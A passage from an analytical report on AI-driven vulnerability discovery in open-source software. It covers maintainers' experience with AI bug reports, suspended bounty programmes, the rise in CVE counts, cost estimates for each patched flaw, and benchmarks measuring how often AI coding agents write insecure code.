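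OpenSSL has also received good AI reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation rates Anthropic's as highly as human ones, though he told Help Net Security that the AI reports of about 18 months earlier had been "appalling". Much of the difference in quality comes from whether a report includes a reproducer, a script or program that triggers the flaw. A reproducer proves that the problem exists, and developers can turn it into a test for the fix. Without one, the maintainers have to write their own.

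A report can identify a real bug but wrongly call it a vulnerability. When curl joined the OSS Scanner, Anthropic sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities on 5 November. After reviewing the full batch, the curl team initially judged that five were vulnerabilities, one fewer than in the partial count given earlier. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and the remaining report suggested a patch that would have introduced the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but only one in nine identified a vulnerability by curl's standards. Those standards had recently become stricter, because Stenberg wants to reject flaws that depend on combinations of options nobody is likely to use.

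### FFmpeg's quarrel with Google

In 2025, Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in FFmpeg's code for a video format used by the games company LucasArts. The bug affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995, according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. FFmpeg's volunteers fixed it, but publicly asked whether it was fair for "trillion-dollar corporations" to search "people's hobby code" with AI and leave the repairs to volunteers.

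Google uses FFmpeg in Chrome and YouTube, so FFmpeg's volunteers were in effect doing unpaid work on Google's products. They wanted Google to send patches or money along with its reports. Google added to the pressure on them by giving public notice within a week of each report and setting a 90-day deadline. PiunikaWeb (2025) notes that most of the flaws were of low or medium severity and that Google supplied no ready-made patches.

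Google bases its policy on the view that a flaw endangers users whether or not anyone reports it, and that companies shipping the code need early warning that a fix is coming. An attacker can choose which format to use, so a malicious file could endanger people who have never played the game if their software includes that decoder. This weakens the objection that the game is old. Calling the finding "slop" was therefore unfair, but this doesn't settle who should pay for the repair.

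Google has since moved towards the volunteers' position on patches and money. In July 2026, it began attaching patches to some OSS-Fuzz reports. It also contributed to a $12.5 million fund for maintainers that the Linux Foundation announced in March. It is unclear whether the quarrel prompted either step. Google has moved further from the volunteers' position on deadlines, since Project Zero is shortening its 90-day deadline.

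Other volunteers have quit. Nick Wellnhofer resigned as maintainer of libxml2, a library used in all major browsers, because the unpaid work of handling security reports had become unsustainable, according to Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google*.

### Google suspends its own reward programme

A year after the FFmpeg dispute, Google was also receiving more vulnerability reports than it wanted. Its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Programme pays outsiders who find flaws in Google's own open-source projects. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), the programme's staff complained in March 2026 of invented and trivial bugs. They began to require stronger proof for some reports, such as a crash reproduced with OSS-Fuzz.

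That wasn't enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities under the programme. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, it blamed a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain, such as ways to tamper with how it builds or distributes code, and is still handling reports it received before the suspension. It suggested researchers try its other reward programmes, including one that pays for patches, and plans to give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

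Stenberg says slop is practically gone, while Google says most automated reports are invalid. Their experiences may differ because Google was still offering money for reports and curl was not. Google may also count real but harmless bugs as invalid. Curl's team would do the same with most of the OSS Scanner's findings if it had to decide whether to pay for them. Google hasn't published the number of reports or a breakdown of why it rejected them.

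The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in many open-source projects, paused its payments in 2026. HackerOne, the company that runs it, said that more flaws were being found than the projects could fix, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts*. The Node.js project still accepts reports but can no longer pay for them.

### Why the kernel's CVE count rose

Two years ago, Linux kernel maintainers received two or three security reports a week. In 2026, they received between five and ten a day, according to TechSpot. The number of CVEs in each kernel release also rose, from an average of about 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19 to about 1,000 for version 7.0 and more than 1,500 for 7.2. It may exceed 2,000 for 7.3.

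Kernel developers assign a CVE to nearly any bug that might someday prove to be a vulnerability, so the rise in CVEs doesn't mean the kernel has become four times as dangerous. Jonathan Corbet, a kernel developer and editor, explained in ZDNET's *If all kernel bugs are security bugs* that they do this because the kernel controls the whole computer, so almost any bug in it might help a sufficiently clever attacker. They issued about 800 CVEs in the first months of this policy in 2024. A kernel CVE shows that developers fixed a bug, but is little evidence that anyone could have exploited it. Most of the recent ones are low priority or affect obsolete drivers and features.

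The policy doesn't explain the increase, though, because it was already in force when version 6.9 came out. Kernel developers seem to be fixing many more bugs with possible security consequences. This is more encouraging than the pace of patches for Anthropic's reports, which hardly changed between May and November. But the kernel has far more developers than most open-source projects, and many of them are paid to work on it.

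They have also saved work by deleting code. In 2026, they removed a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, a system for digital telephone lines. The deleted code had contained dozens of CVEs, and removing it also removed any undiscovered flaws.

Much of the remaining work is repetitive. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". He said this was because different people were using the same AI tools to report the same bugs, some of which already had fixes. A maintainer has to read at least part of a duplicate report to recognise it.

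### Fixes that never reach a release

Even after maintainers fix a flaw, the newest released version may still contain it. Projects usually develop new code on a main branch and keep separate branches for released versions. A fix on the main branch protects users of a released version only if someone also copies it to that version's branch, which developers call backporting.

Suppose the toy parser's maintainer adds the missing length check to the main branch but forgets the version 2 branch. The next update to version 2 will still overflow on a nine-byte name. Version 2 users remain exposed even if they install every update, whereas in an ordinary patch gap, installing the latest update solves the problem. Anyone who reads the main branch can learn about the flaw from its fix.

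Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searched open-source projects for security fixes that had not been backported to older versions and found results "in the thousands" (Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). Many of the original fixes named a public security advisory, so the maintainers knew they were repairing a vulnerability. The advisory numbers made the most serious cases easy for Nisimi to find, and they would help an attacker in the same way.

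Nisimi attributes most of the missed backports to poor procedures. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so backporting usually needs a person's attention. Some projects have a label that should trigger an automatic backport, but nobody applies it, or the automation fails. Small teams tend to put features ahead of backporting.

The thousands of results indicate the problem's size only roughly. Nisimi did not say in the interview how many of them maintainers had confirmed, or how many affected versions that maintainers still supported. But the results show another weakness in counts of flaws "patched upstream", which may include flaws as fixed when the patch exists only on a main branch.

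### Money, checking, patches and consent

Companies and maintainers have tried several ways to get more flaws fixed, but nobody appears to have tested them against one another. Projects that receive patches or funding differ from those that don't, which makes comparisons difficult. In June, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked AI companies to publish combined data on the cost of finding flaws and on their dealings with maintainers. This data would help with comparisons if it also included which reports came with a patch.

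The Linux Foundation's $12.5 million fund, with money from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, is meant to help maintainers assess and repair flaws. At curl's estimated cost per report, assessing all 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November would cost between $0.5 million and $4.3 million, which the fund could pay. Finding enough people who know each project's code well would be harder, and new developers take time to learn it. No count of the fixes this money has produced seems to be available.

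Checking reports before sending them saves maintainers from reading false ones, but it helps less at a project like curl, where most reports now describe something real. In June 2026, an engineer from Trail of Bits worked with OpenAI to examine curl for a week and listed 22 issues. About a week later, the curl team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's email of 12 June. That is a smaller share than in Anthropic's unreviewed batch, although the engineer had not claimed that all 22 were serious. An outside expert can confirm that a bug exists, but the project still decides whether it counts as a vulnerability.

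The best evidence favours sending patches. Patch the Planet supplies tested patches and has led to more fixes per day than Anthropic's reports, despite having fewer findings. However, it also works closely with the projects it helps.

Researchers at the password-manager company 1Password tested AI-written patches in August and found that 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved, and only about 26% fixed it without causing other problems. Giving the models more background information about the program improved the results. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide (2026) tells developers to require both automated tests and human review before accepting a patch from a model. At curl, a few of the OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long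 report and write the fix.

Opt-in delivery lets maintainers decide whether they have time for reports. Of the 41 real problems in Anthropic's batch, curl's team had dealt with 30 by the time Stenberg wrote about the batch later in November. That share is much higher than for Anthropic's reports overall. Other projects may not do as well, because curl has a full-time lead developer and an unusually disciplined team. The team also spread the reports over several days to soften their impact.

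Since 26 October, curl's team has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can also read the tracker, and will sometimes learn of a flaw weeks before a release fixes it. Stenberg accepts that risk because the team can no longer handle every report alone. He may reconsider curl's participation in the OSS Scanner if its findings remain trivial.

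## How many flaws have been removed, and at what cost

Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, has announced 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities in open-source code. Its research team, Unit 42, reports in *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* that a system called NOVA found them in two months by searching 3,915 projects. Anthropic's outside firms had confirmed fewer than half as many by November 2026.

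### NOVA's 14,090 findings

NOVA combines models from several companies. Some agents read a project's code and rank the places that look dangerous. Others write a proof of concept, a small program or input that demonstrates a flaw, and NOVA reruns it in a clean environment. People take no part until the final review.

Replaying a proof is a good way to catch invented flaws, but it is less useful for determining whether a project forbids the behaviour. This matters here because only 8% of NOVA's findings belong to the types that fuzzers usually catch, and many of the rest concern permissions or access to files. A replay can show that one user can read another's file, but not whether the developers meant to allow it. Curl's team had this problem with most of the reports in Anthropic's batch.

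Outsiders can't check Unit 42's findings. When Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* examined the claim, Unit 42 had not named any affected project, published a CVE or said when it had reported any of the flaws. Unit 42 says it is working with maintainers and clearinghouses, organisations that coordinate such reports, but doesn't give the number of patches. Its report also advertises a Palo Alto Networks product that blocks attacks on unpatched flaws, so the company benefits if customers believe there are many such flaws.

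Unit 42 calls 99.4% of the flaws previously unreported because only 85 matched a public record. But public records leave out private reports, and Anthropic alone had thousands of private reports waiting for a fix in 2026. Most of the 85 became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them, so others were evidently finding some of the same flaws at about the same time.

The findings are also unevenly distributed across projects. In languages such as PHP, C and Java, 82 projects account for 57% of the findings, an average of about 97 each. The other 3,833 projects, in Go and JavaScript, average 1.6 each.

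The total of 14,090 may include some flaws more than once. Unit 42 lists 4,141 "downstream exposures", cases where an application can reach a flaw in a package it depends on. If the total includes these, as the report's wording suggests, about 9,950 separate flaws need fixing, because repairing a package also protects the applications that use it once they update.

### The partners' 129,000

The companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. That count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, according to CNA, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The partners that did not answer presumably found flaws too, but those with impressive results may have been more likely to answer, so Anthropic's estimate may be too high.

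Most of this work was on the partners' own software, much of which is closed source. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first update on the project. Palo Alto Networks used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to find 75 flaws in its own products, more than seven times its usual monthly number, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026).

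"Verified" here means that the partners told Anthropic the flaws were real. The total was published without a count of how many flaws were fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without telling anyone.

Most of this work does not appear in public records. In *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 CVE records published in the first ten months of 2026. At least 39,000 of the partners' flaws therefore cannot have had a CVE of their own, and the number is probably much higher because most CVEs come from other sources.

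### TitanCA's 203 fixes

A far smaller academic count is easier to trust. TitanCA, a project of Singapore Management University and the Singapore government's technology agency, had found 203 flaws by March 2026, and developers had confirmed and fixed all of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *TitanCA* that 118 of the flaws have CVEs, which the team lists publicly.

TitanCA monitors code from over 127,000 GitHub repositories. It first compares each changed function with a database of known vulnerable ones, because developers often copy faulty code. If nothing matches, a model trained to explain its reasoning examines the function. Anything that still looks suspicious goes to four agents. One argues that the code is vulnerable, another argues that it is not, a third summarises the argument and a fourth decides.

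The team originally ran the trial alongside the cheaper checks, found this wasteful, and moved the trial to the end. It does not say what either arrangement cost. It also doesn't say how many reports developers rejected or ignored, so the perfect repair rate may reflect a decision to count only fixed flaws.

### The cases side by side

An empty cell in this table means nobody appears to have published the figure. Lbath and colleagues counted 87 reports on Big Sleep's public tracker in October 2026, and developers had fixed 82 of them.

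| Case and date | Code searched | Candidates | Confirmed | Reported | Patched upstream | Published cost | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen, November 2024 | 272 projects | | 26 | | | | Google |
| DARPA's final, real flaws only, August 2025 | 24 projects | | 25 | | | $355,500, including the search for planted flaws | Organisers and finalists |
| CodeMender, October 2025 | | | | | 72 | | Google DeepMind |
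| Fuzzing Brain, February 2026 | 26 projects | | 43 | 62 | 36 | | The team |
| TitanCA, March 2026 | 127,000 repositories | | 203 | | 203 | | The TitanCA team |
| Firefox 150, April 2026 | Firefox | | 271 | Own code | 271 | | Mozilla |
| Chrome 149 and 150, June 2026 | Chrome | | | Own code | 1,072, by all methods | | Google |
| Glasswing partners, July 2026 | Mostly their own software | | 129,000 | | | | The partners |
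| NOVA, 2026 | 3,915 projects | | 14,090 | | | | Unit 42 |
| Big Sleep, October 2026 | | | | 87 | 82 | | Lbath and colleagues |
| OpenAI's kernel run, October 2026 | 2.8 million lines of Linux | 2,308 | 948 | Hundreds | 61 | $1,213,430 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's scans, November 2026 | Over 1,000 projects | 37,966 | 6,009 | 5,087 | 629 | About $30,000, for OpenBSD and FFmpeg only | Anthropic and outside firms |
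| Patch the Planet, November 2026 | 72 codebases | | | 2,055 | 472 | | Trail of Bits |

The cost column has the most missing entries. OpenAI's kernel run is the only large search of real code with figures for both the total cost of using the model and the number of distinct flaws.

### Why the totals cannot be added

The total of the "confirmed" column, about 151,000 flaws, is meaningless. The Glasswing partners account for 85% of it, mostly with flaws in software that nobody outside those companies can inspect.

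Different searchers also find the same flaws. According to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites, within six weeks in autumn 2026, and attackers tried to use it before the agreed publication date. The amount of overlap is hard to estimate. When Unit 42 ran several models on the same 14 projects, the most productive model found 235 flaws, including 185 that no other model found, which suggests little overlap. But other people had apparently found a good number of OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws. Overlap is probably much greater in code like the kernel, which many people are searching, than in a small Go package.

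Each project also sets its own threshold for what it counts. OpenAI's 948 includes only flaws with a working exploit that gives root access. Mozilla's 271 includes low-severity bugs, and Patch the Planet's 2,055 issues include many that aren't vulnerabilities. Severity ratings also depend on which version of the standard scale is used. Unit 42 rated 28.6% of its findings high or critical under version 3.1 and 39.7% under version 4.0.

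"Confirmed" can mean that a program replayed a proof (NOVA), that a hired expert agreed (Anthropic) or that the project's developers agreed (TitanCA). An unconfirmed flaw may still be real. OpenAI's agents could not reproduce 584 candidate flaws in the Linux kernel, but only about 3% of these came from a mistake in the model's analysis, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*.

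### At least 950 flaws patched in open-source code

A lower bound should include only flaws that a model helped find, that developers patched, and that someone other than the model judged to be vulnerabilities. Five of the counts meet these criteria fairly well.

For Anthropic, the bound counts only some of the 629 patches. Lbath and colleagues divide them into 464 for reports that an outside firm had reviewed and 165 for reports sent without that review. The bound leaves out the 165 because some may be ordinary bugs. It also subtracts 18 findings that Garrity found developers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

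| Source | Patched flaws |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, reviewed reports only | 446 |
| Firefox 150 | 271 |
| TitanCA | 203 |
| Big Sleep | 82 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 36 |
| Total | 1,038 |

These five counts should overlap little. Developers had fixed the flaws from TitanCA and Fuzzing Brain by March 2026, before Anthropic sent most of its reports, and Mozilla found the Firefox flaws with its own system. Big Sleep is the most likely to have found some of the same flaws as Anthropic. If all 82 of Big Sleep's flaws also appeared in another row, the total would be 956, so about 950 is a defensible minimum for early November 2026.

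The true number is probably much higher. The count leaves out Chrome, the largest omission, because Google does not say which fixes came from AI. By the rough estimate given earlier, about 980 of the 1,072 fixes in Chrome 149 and 150 came from AI, which alone would double the lower bound. Adding those and Patch the Planet's 472 merged patches gives roughly 2,400, although some of the patches fix ordinary bugs.

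The bound also omits:

- CodeMender's 72 fixes, because the agent may have repaired flaws that people found
- the 61 fixed kernel flaws, because OpenAI may not have prompted the fixes
- Firefox flaws that Mozilla's AI system found but that developers fixed in other releases
- fixes that maintainers never announced
- flaws found by the many individuals who use AI and report under their own names.

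The bound could also be too high, because a patch does not always remove the whole flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes, all from before language models, were incomplete. At that rate, around 70 of the 950 flaws would still be partly open. The bound also doesn't measure how many users have installed the patches.

### The full cost of a removed flaw

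The full cost per removed flaw is:

**(search + triage + patch + release) ÷ flaws fixed**

The cost of search covers model fees, computers and the people who run them. Triage adds costs both before and after reports reach the project. Patch costs cover writing, reviewing and testing the fix, and release costs cover copying it to older versions, writing an advisory and publishing an update. Users have their own costs for installing the update.

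Unfixed reports raise the cost of each removed flaw, because the searcher pays to find and check every flaw, whether or not developers fix it. Developers spend time on a release only when they have a fix. If *s* and *t* are the search and triage costs per flaw found, *f* and *r* are the patch and release costs per flaw fixed, and *p* is the share of found flaws that developers fix, the cost of each removed flaw is (*s* + *t*)/*p* + *f* + *r*.

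OpenAI's kernel run provides a real value for *s*. Its model fees came to $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws, and that includes a draft patch. Nobody has published the rest, so the example assumes:

- four hours of triage for each flaw found
- eight hours for developers to review, correct and test each patch that they accept
- four hours to release each fix
- $70 an hour for all of this work, the rate used earlier for a junior engineer.

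Finding and checking a flaw then costs $1,560, and fixing and releasing it costs another $840. The result depends mostly on *p*. The table uses the shares that Lbath and colleagues calculated for other programmes.

| Share patched | Programme with that share | Flaws fixed out of 948 | Cost per removed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | Big Sleep | 891 | $2,500 |
| 58% | Fuzzing Brain | 550 | $3,500 |
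| 25% | Anthropic, reviewed reports | 237 | $7,100 |
| 5% | Anthropic, unreviewed reports | 47 | $32,000 |

The same search can therefore look 13 times as expensive depending on what share of the reported flaws developers fix. For the kernel, 25% may be the most realistic of the four shares in the short term. Syzbot, which has fuzzed the kernel automatically for years without language models, sent 8,387 reports between 2019 and 2023, and developers fixed 26% of them within 90 days. But OpenAI sends patches and working exploits with its reports, which should help developers fix more of them.

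If 25% of flaws are patched, doubling the hourly rate to $140 raises the cost per removed flaw from $7,100 to about $9,000. Halving the model fees instead lowers it to $4,500, and doubling the share patched lowers it to $4,000. *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (Infobae, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes its costs as an upper limit because it expects better tools to make the process cheaper. That is plausible for model fees, but even if the search were free, each removed flaw would still cost about $2,000 in human work under these assumptions.

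The assumed hours may be too high. Patch the Planet offers each selected project a full week of a Trail of Bits engineer's time. If each of its 72 codebases received one 40-hour week, the engineers spent about six hours on each of the 472 merged patches, including the time spent searching for flaws. In the example, each removed flaw takes 28 hours at a 25% share. The difference is partly because the six hours exclude the maintainers' time and many of Patch the Planet's issues were simpler than a kernel flaw. Some projects may also have received more than a week.

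The cost at a 25% share rises to about $11,700 if we leave out flaws that other searches also found and count only the 545 kernel flaws from OpenAI's run that seemed to be new.

The share of reported flaws that have been patched also changes over time. For Anthropic's reports, it rose from 6% in May to about 18% in late August, then fell to 12% in November after a surge of new reports in the autumn. More of the flaws already reported will be patched, so a cost per patched flaw calculated today overstates the eventual figure.

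Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes differ in their targets, severity and age, so the way a searcher sends reports cannot explain the whole difference in the share of reports fixed. Big Sleep's 87 reports were a small selection that people had checked. A programme that sent 5,000 reports with equal care might still get a lower share fixed, because the same maintainers would have far more to do.

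### How much of the rise in recorded flaws is due to AI

The US National Vulnerability Database, which collects CVE records and adds details such as severity, recorded 49,920 vulnerabilities in 2025. It had recorded 46,872 for 2026 by the end of July, according to The Hacker News. That is about 6,700 a month, up from 4,160 a month in 2025. The increase then accelerated. Using the CVE programme's own list, Lbath and colleagues counted 4,302 records for January 2026 and 16,949 for October.

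The 950 patched flaws equal about 1% of the number of CVE records published in the first ten months of 2026. The comparison is loose because one CVE can cover many flaws, as with Firefox. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

The number of CVE records for January to October rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026, an increase of about 50,100. Records that list an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in those ten months of 2026, so they account for at least 2,000 of the additional records, or 4%. This is a very low minimum, because only 43% of the 2026 records list any finder, and a person who used AI can give only their own name.

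Earlier growth gives a rough upper estimate of how many of the additional records are due to AI. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of records that vendors and projects issued for their own software never grew by more than 30% in a year. If all records had grown by 30% in 2026, there would have been about 51,500 by the end of October. The actual total was 38,200 higher, and this excess makes up 76% of the rise. AI can't be responsible for all of the excess, because GitHub and VulnCheck, two of the six issuers that account for two-thirds of the increase, have been adding records for old flaws.

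The research group Epoch AI is almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the rise, but allows for other causes. Several patterns suggest that AI's share is well above 4%. Records that vendors and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, and these organisations can scan all their code with the new models. People or groups with no earlier credit received 70% of the finder credits, up from 51% in 2025, as one would expect if AI lets less experienced people find flaws. In software where researchers could date the faulty code, severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month between July and October as in 2025. Lbath and colleagues conclude that these changes fit the arrival of language models, but that no one can yet tell from the records how much of the increase the models caused.

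## How many flaws AI-written code adds

Some of the vulnerabilities published in 2026 were in code that an AI model had written months earlier. News reports often confuse three measures of this problem. Benchmarks measure how often a model writes insecure code on test tasks. Repository studies measure the number of flaws per file or per line in AI-written code from real projects. Trackers count published vulnerabilities that someone has traced to an AI-written change. The sources below give a failure rate of 58%, one flaw in 1,739 lines and a total of 78 published vulnerabilities, which don't contradict one another because they measure different things.

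### Benchmarks of secure coding

Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University ran the best-known early test in 2021. They asked GitHub Copilot, then a new programming assistant, to complete short programs in which it would be easy to introduce known types of flaw. Roughly 40% of the completed programs were vulnerable, according to The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026). Each task needed only about 20 lines of code, and the researchers did not test whether the code worked.

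Newer benchmarks test whether code works as well as whether it is secure, because a program that does nothing would pass a test of security alone. *BaxBench* (2025) tests how well models write the server side of web applications. It combines 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. For a calculator, the benchmark first checks that the server answers a sum correctly, then sends it program code instead of a sum to see whether the server runs it. According to the *BaxBench* website, 62% of the best model's solutions were wrong or insecure, and about half of all working solutions were insecure.

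Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested code that agents wrote for existing projects. Vibe coding means describing software in plain language and accepting an agent's code with little review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, they took the version of a project just before a commit that fixed a known vulnerability, and deleted the whole feature that contained the flaw. The agent receives the rest of the project and a description of the missing feature, which does not mention the flaw. Its code must pass the project's ordinary tests, and then security tests based on those the developers added with the fix.

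One task, from the web framework Django, is to write a function that checks passwords. If an account has no usable password, a secure version takes about as long as a real check. The agent's version returned immediately, so an attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the replies. The ordinary tests did not detect this flaw.

The best-performing agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but that code was also secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of flaw to avoid, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose only to 15.1%.

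Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, now runs an extended version with 200 tasks from 108 projects (*AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*). The fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs looks for solutions that a model recalled or looked up and counts them as failures (Compagna, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, 2026). The table also uses scores from Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026) and Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*.

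| Agent and model | Tested in 2026 | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | November | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% |

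The newest model in the table has a secure share almost five times that of the oldest. Fable 5.2's score for working code is low largely because Endor Labs rejected 63 solutions that the model had recalled from training. The remaining solutions cover a different mix of tasks, so its 43% isn't a reliable sign of progress over Fable 5.1.

Veracode, another company that sells security testing, reports almost no progress. The models it tests pass an average of 56% of security tests, up from 55%, according to its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report: AI Is Writing More of Your Code but Security Hasn’t Caught Up*. The tests cover four programming languages and four types of flaw. In the summer of 2026, Veracode gave 80 tasks to 11 new models. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%, according to the report's summary page.

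The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. Veracode's headline figure is an average over more than 100 models, many of them old or small, so it would barely change if only the strongest models improved. Programmers mostly use the strong ones. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude and GPT-6 led the rankings by late October, although AI-written code still often failed security checks.

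### Why a failure rate is not a rate per line

A high failure rate on SusVibes is not evidence that AI writes less secure code than people do, because every task is a feature that a human developer first implemented insecurely. The original developers would therefore score 0% for security, compared with 36.9% for Fable 5.1. This comparison is unfair to people, because the benchmark leaves out the features they wrote securely the first time.

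You can't estimate how many flaws AI-written code adds by multiplying the amount of code by the SusVibes failure rate, because most changes to a project have little to do with security and the benchmark doesn't measure how common risky changes are. If one change in 50 were as risky as a SusVibes task, a 58% failure rate would produce about 12 flaws per 1,000 changes. If one in 500 were that risky, it would produce about one.

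Converting the rate to lines of code has the same problem. The reference solutions in SusVibes average 175 lines, so a 58% failure rate would mean roughly one flaw per 300 lines. That figure would apply only to a program made entirely of features chosen because they had vulnerabilities before. Even for such a program, it would leave out some flaws the agent introduced, because the security tests check for only one known flaw in each task.

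Benchmarks also leave out what happens to code after a model writes it. A maintainer may reject it, a fuzzer may crash it, or a scan like the one in Chrome may stop it before release. But a model may do worse in a project that is already insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes an experiment that gave agents the same tasks in secure and insecure versions of the surrounding code. It used 96 web server tasks and 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects.

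The agents copied flaws from the insecure code. In the toy parser example, an agent that writes a second parser is more likely to leave out the length check if the first one lacks it. Prompts could make the copying more or less frequent but did not prevent it. The agents often recognised the flaws when the researchers asked them to review their own work, so a separate review step might catch many of them. Maintainers who remove a flaw may also prevent agents from copying it later.

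### Flaws in AI-written code from real projects

*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined 7,703 GitHub files that explicitly credited an AI tool, which was ChatGPT in 91.5% of cases. It found no known type of flaw in 87.9% of the files. Flaws were most common in Python files, affecting 16% to 18.5% of them depending on the tool, compared with about 9% for JavaScript and 2.5% to 7% for TypeScript.

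Python files credited to Copilot had one detected flaw per 1,739 lines. The rate calculated from SusVibes, one per 300 lines, is almost six times as high. The gap is unsurprising, because ordinary files contain a lot of code that poses no security risk. The Copilot files are also an odd sample, because few programmers label a file as AI-written, and those who do may be unusually careful or unusually inexperienced. Most of the code came from tools that are now obsolete.

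Other researchers identify AI authors from commits. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) covers 6,699 repositories and uses the account that made the change, the author's name and email address, and any "co-authored-by" line in the commit message. Coding agents often add this line automatically.

These signals can wrongly mark code as AI-written. Anyone can type a false co-author line, and a person's name can resemble a tool's, as *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out. More often, AI-written code lacks the signals. Projects commonly "squash" several commits into one when they accept a change, which can delete the co-author lines. Vaughan (2026), in *Agentic Very Much*, describes an earlier study in which 41.2% of projects with configuration files for coding agents had no trace of an agent in their commits.

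Researchers count unlabelled AI code as human-written, which makes the flaw rates of AI and human code look closer than they are. Suppose that AI code has twice as many flaws per line as human code, that AI wrote a quarter of all code, and that half of the AI code is labelled. The code counted as human-written then contains one AI line for every six human lines, and the labelled AI code appears to have 1.75 times as many flaws per line instead of twice as many. If AI wrote 60% of the code, the apparent ratio would fall to 1.4.

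A third method is to train software to recognise AI-written code from the code itself. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) applies such a detector to the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. Some types of flaw were overrepresented in the code it identified as AI-written. Almost identical insecure passages also appeared in unrelated projects, apparently because the models repeated the same mistakes for different people. Where people reviewed AI-written changes only superficially, the flaws lasted longer and spread to more files.

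The same study found that AI mostly wrote tests, documentation, and routine code that connects other parts of a program, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security settings. Comparing flaws per line is therefore misleading, because people who write the riskiest parts may add more serious flaws even if they are more careful than AI.

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java written by people and by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk vulnerabilities, while the human code had more problems that make code hard to maintain. Given the models tested, the result may not hold for the agents people use now. *Between the Commits* (2026) notes a similar weakness in an earlier comparison that relied mainly on code from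 the time of GPT-3.5.

Most of these comparisons also depend on static analysis, which raises false alarms and misses flaws like Temporal's, so the "vulnerabilities" they count are only candidates. The error rates seem unlikely to be the same for human and AI code, because analysers look for fixed patterns, which repetitive AI code may match more often. The ratio of flaws in AI code to flaws in human code may therefore be wrong too.

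A fair comparison would give people and models the same tasks and check the results the same way. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) says that most benchmarks have no matching human code, and that repository studies don't compare each piece of AI code with a human version of the same function. The published evidence therefore gives a rough flaw density for older AI code, but no reliable ratio between the flaw rates of today's agents and human programmers.

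### Tracing a published flaw to an AI author

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab started the Vibe Security Radar in May 2025 to count published vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. The lab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains how it works.

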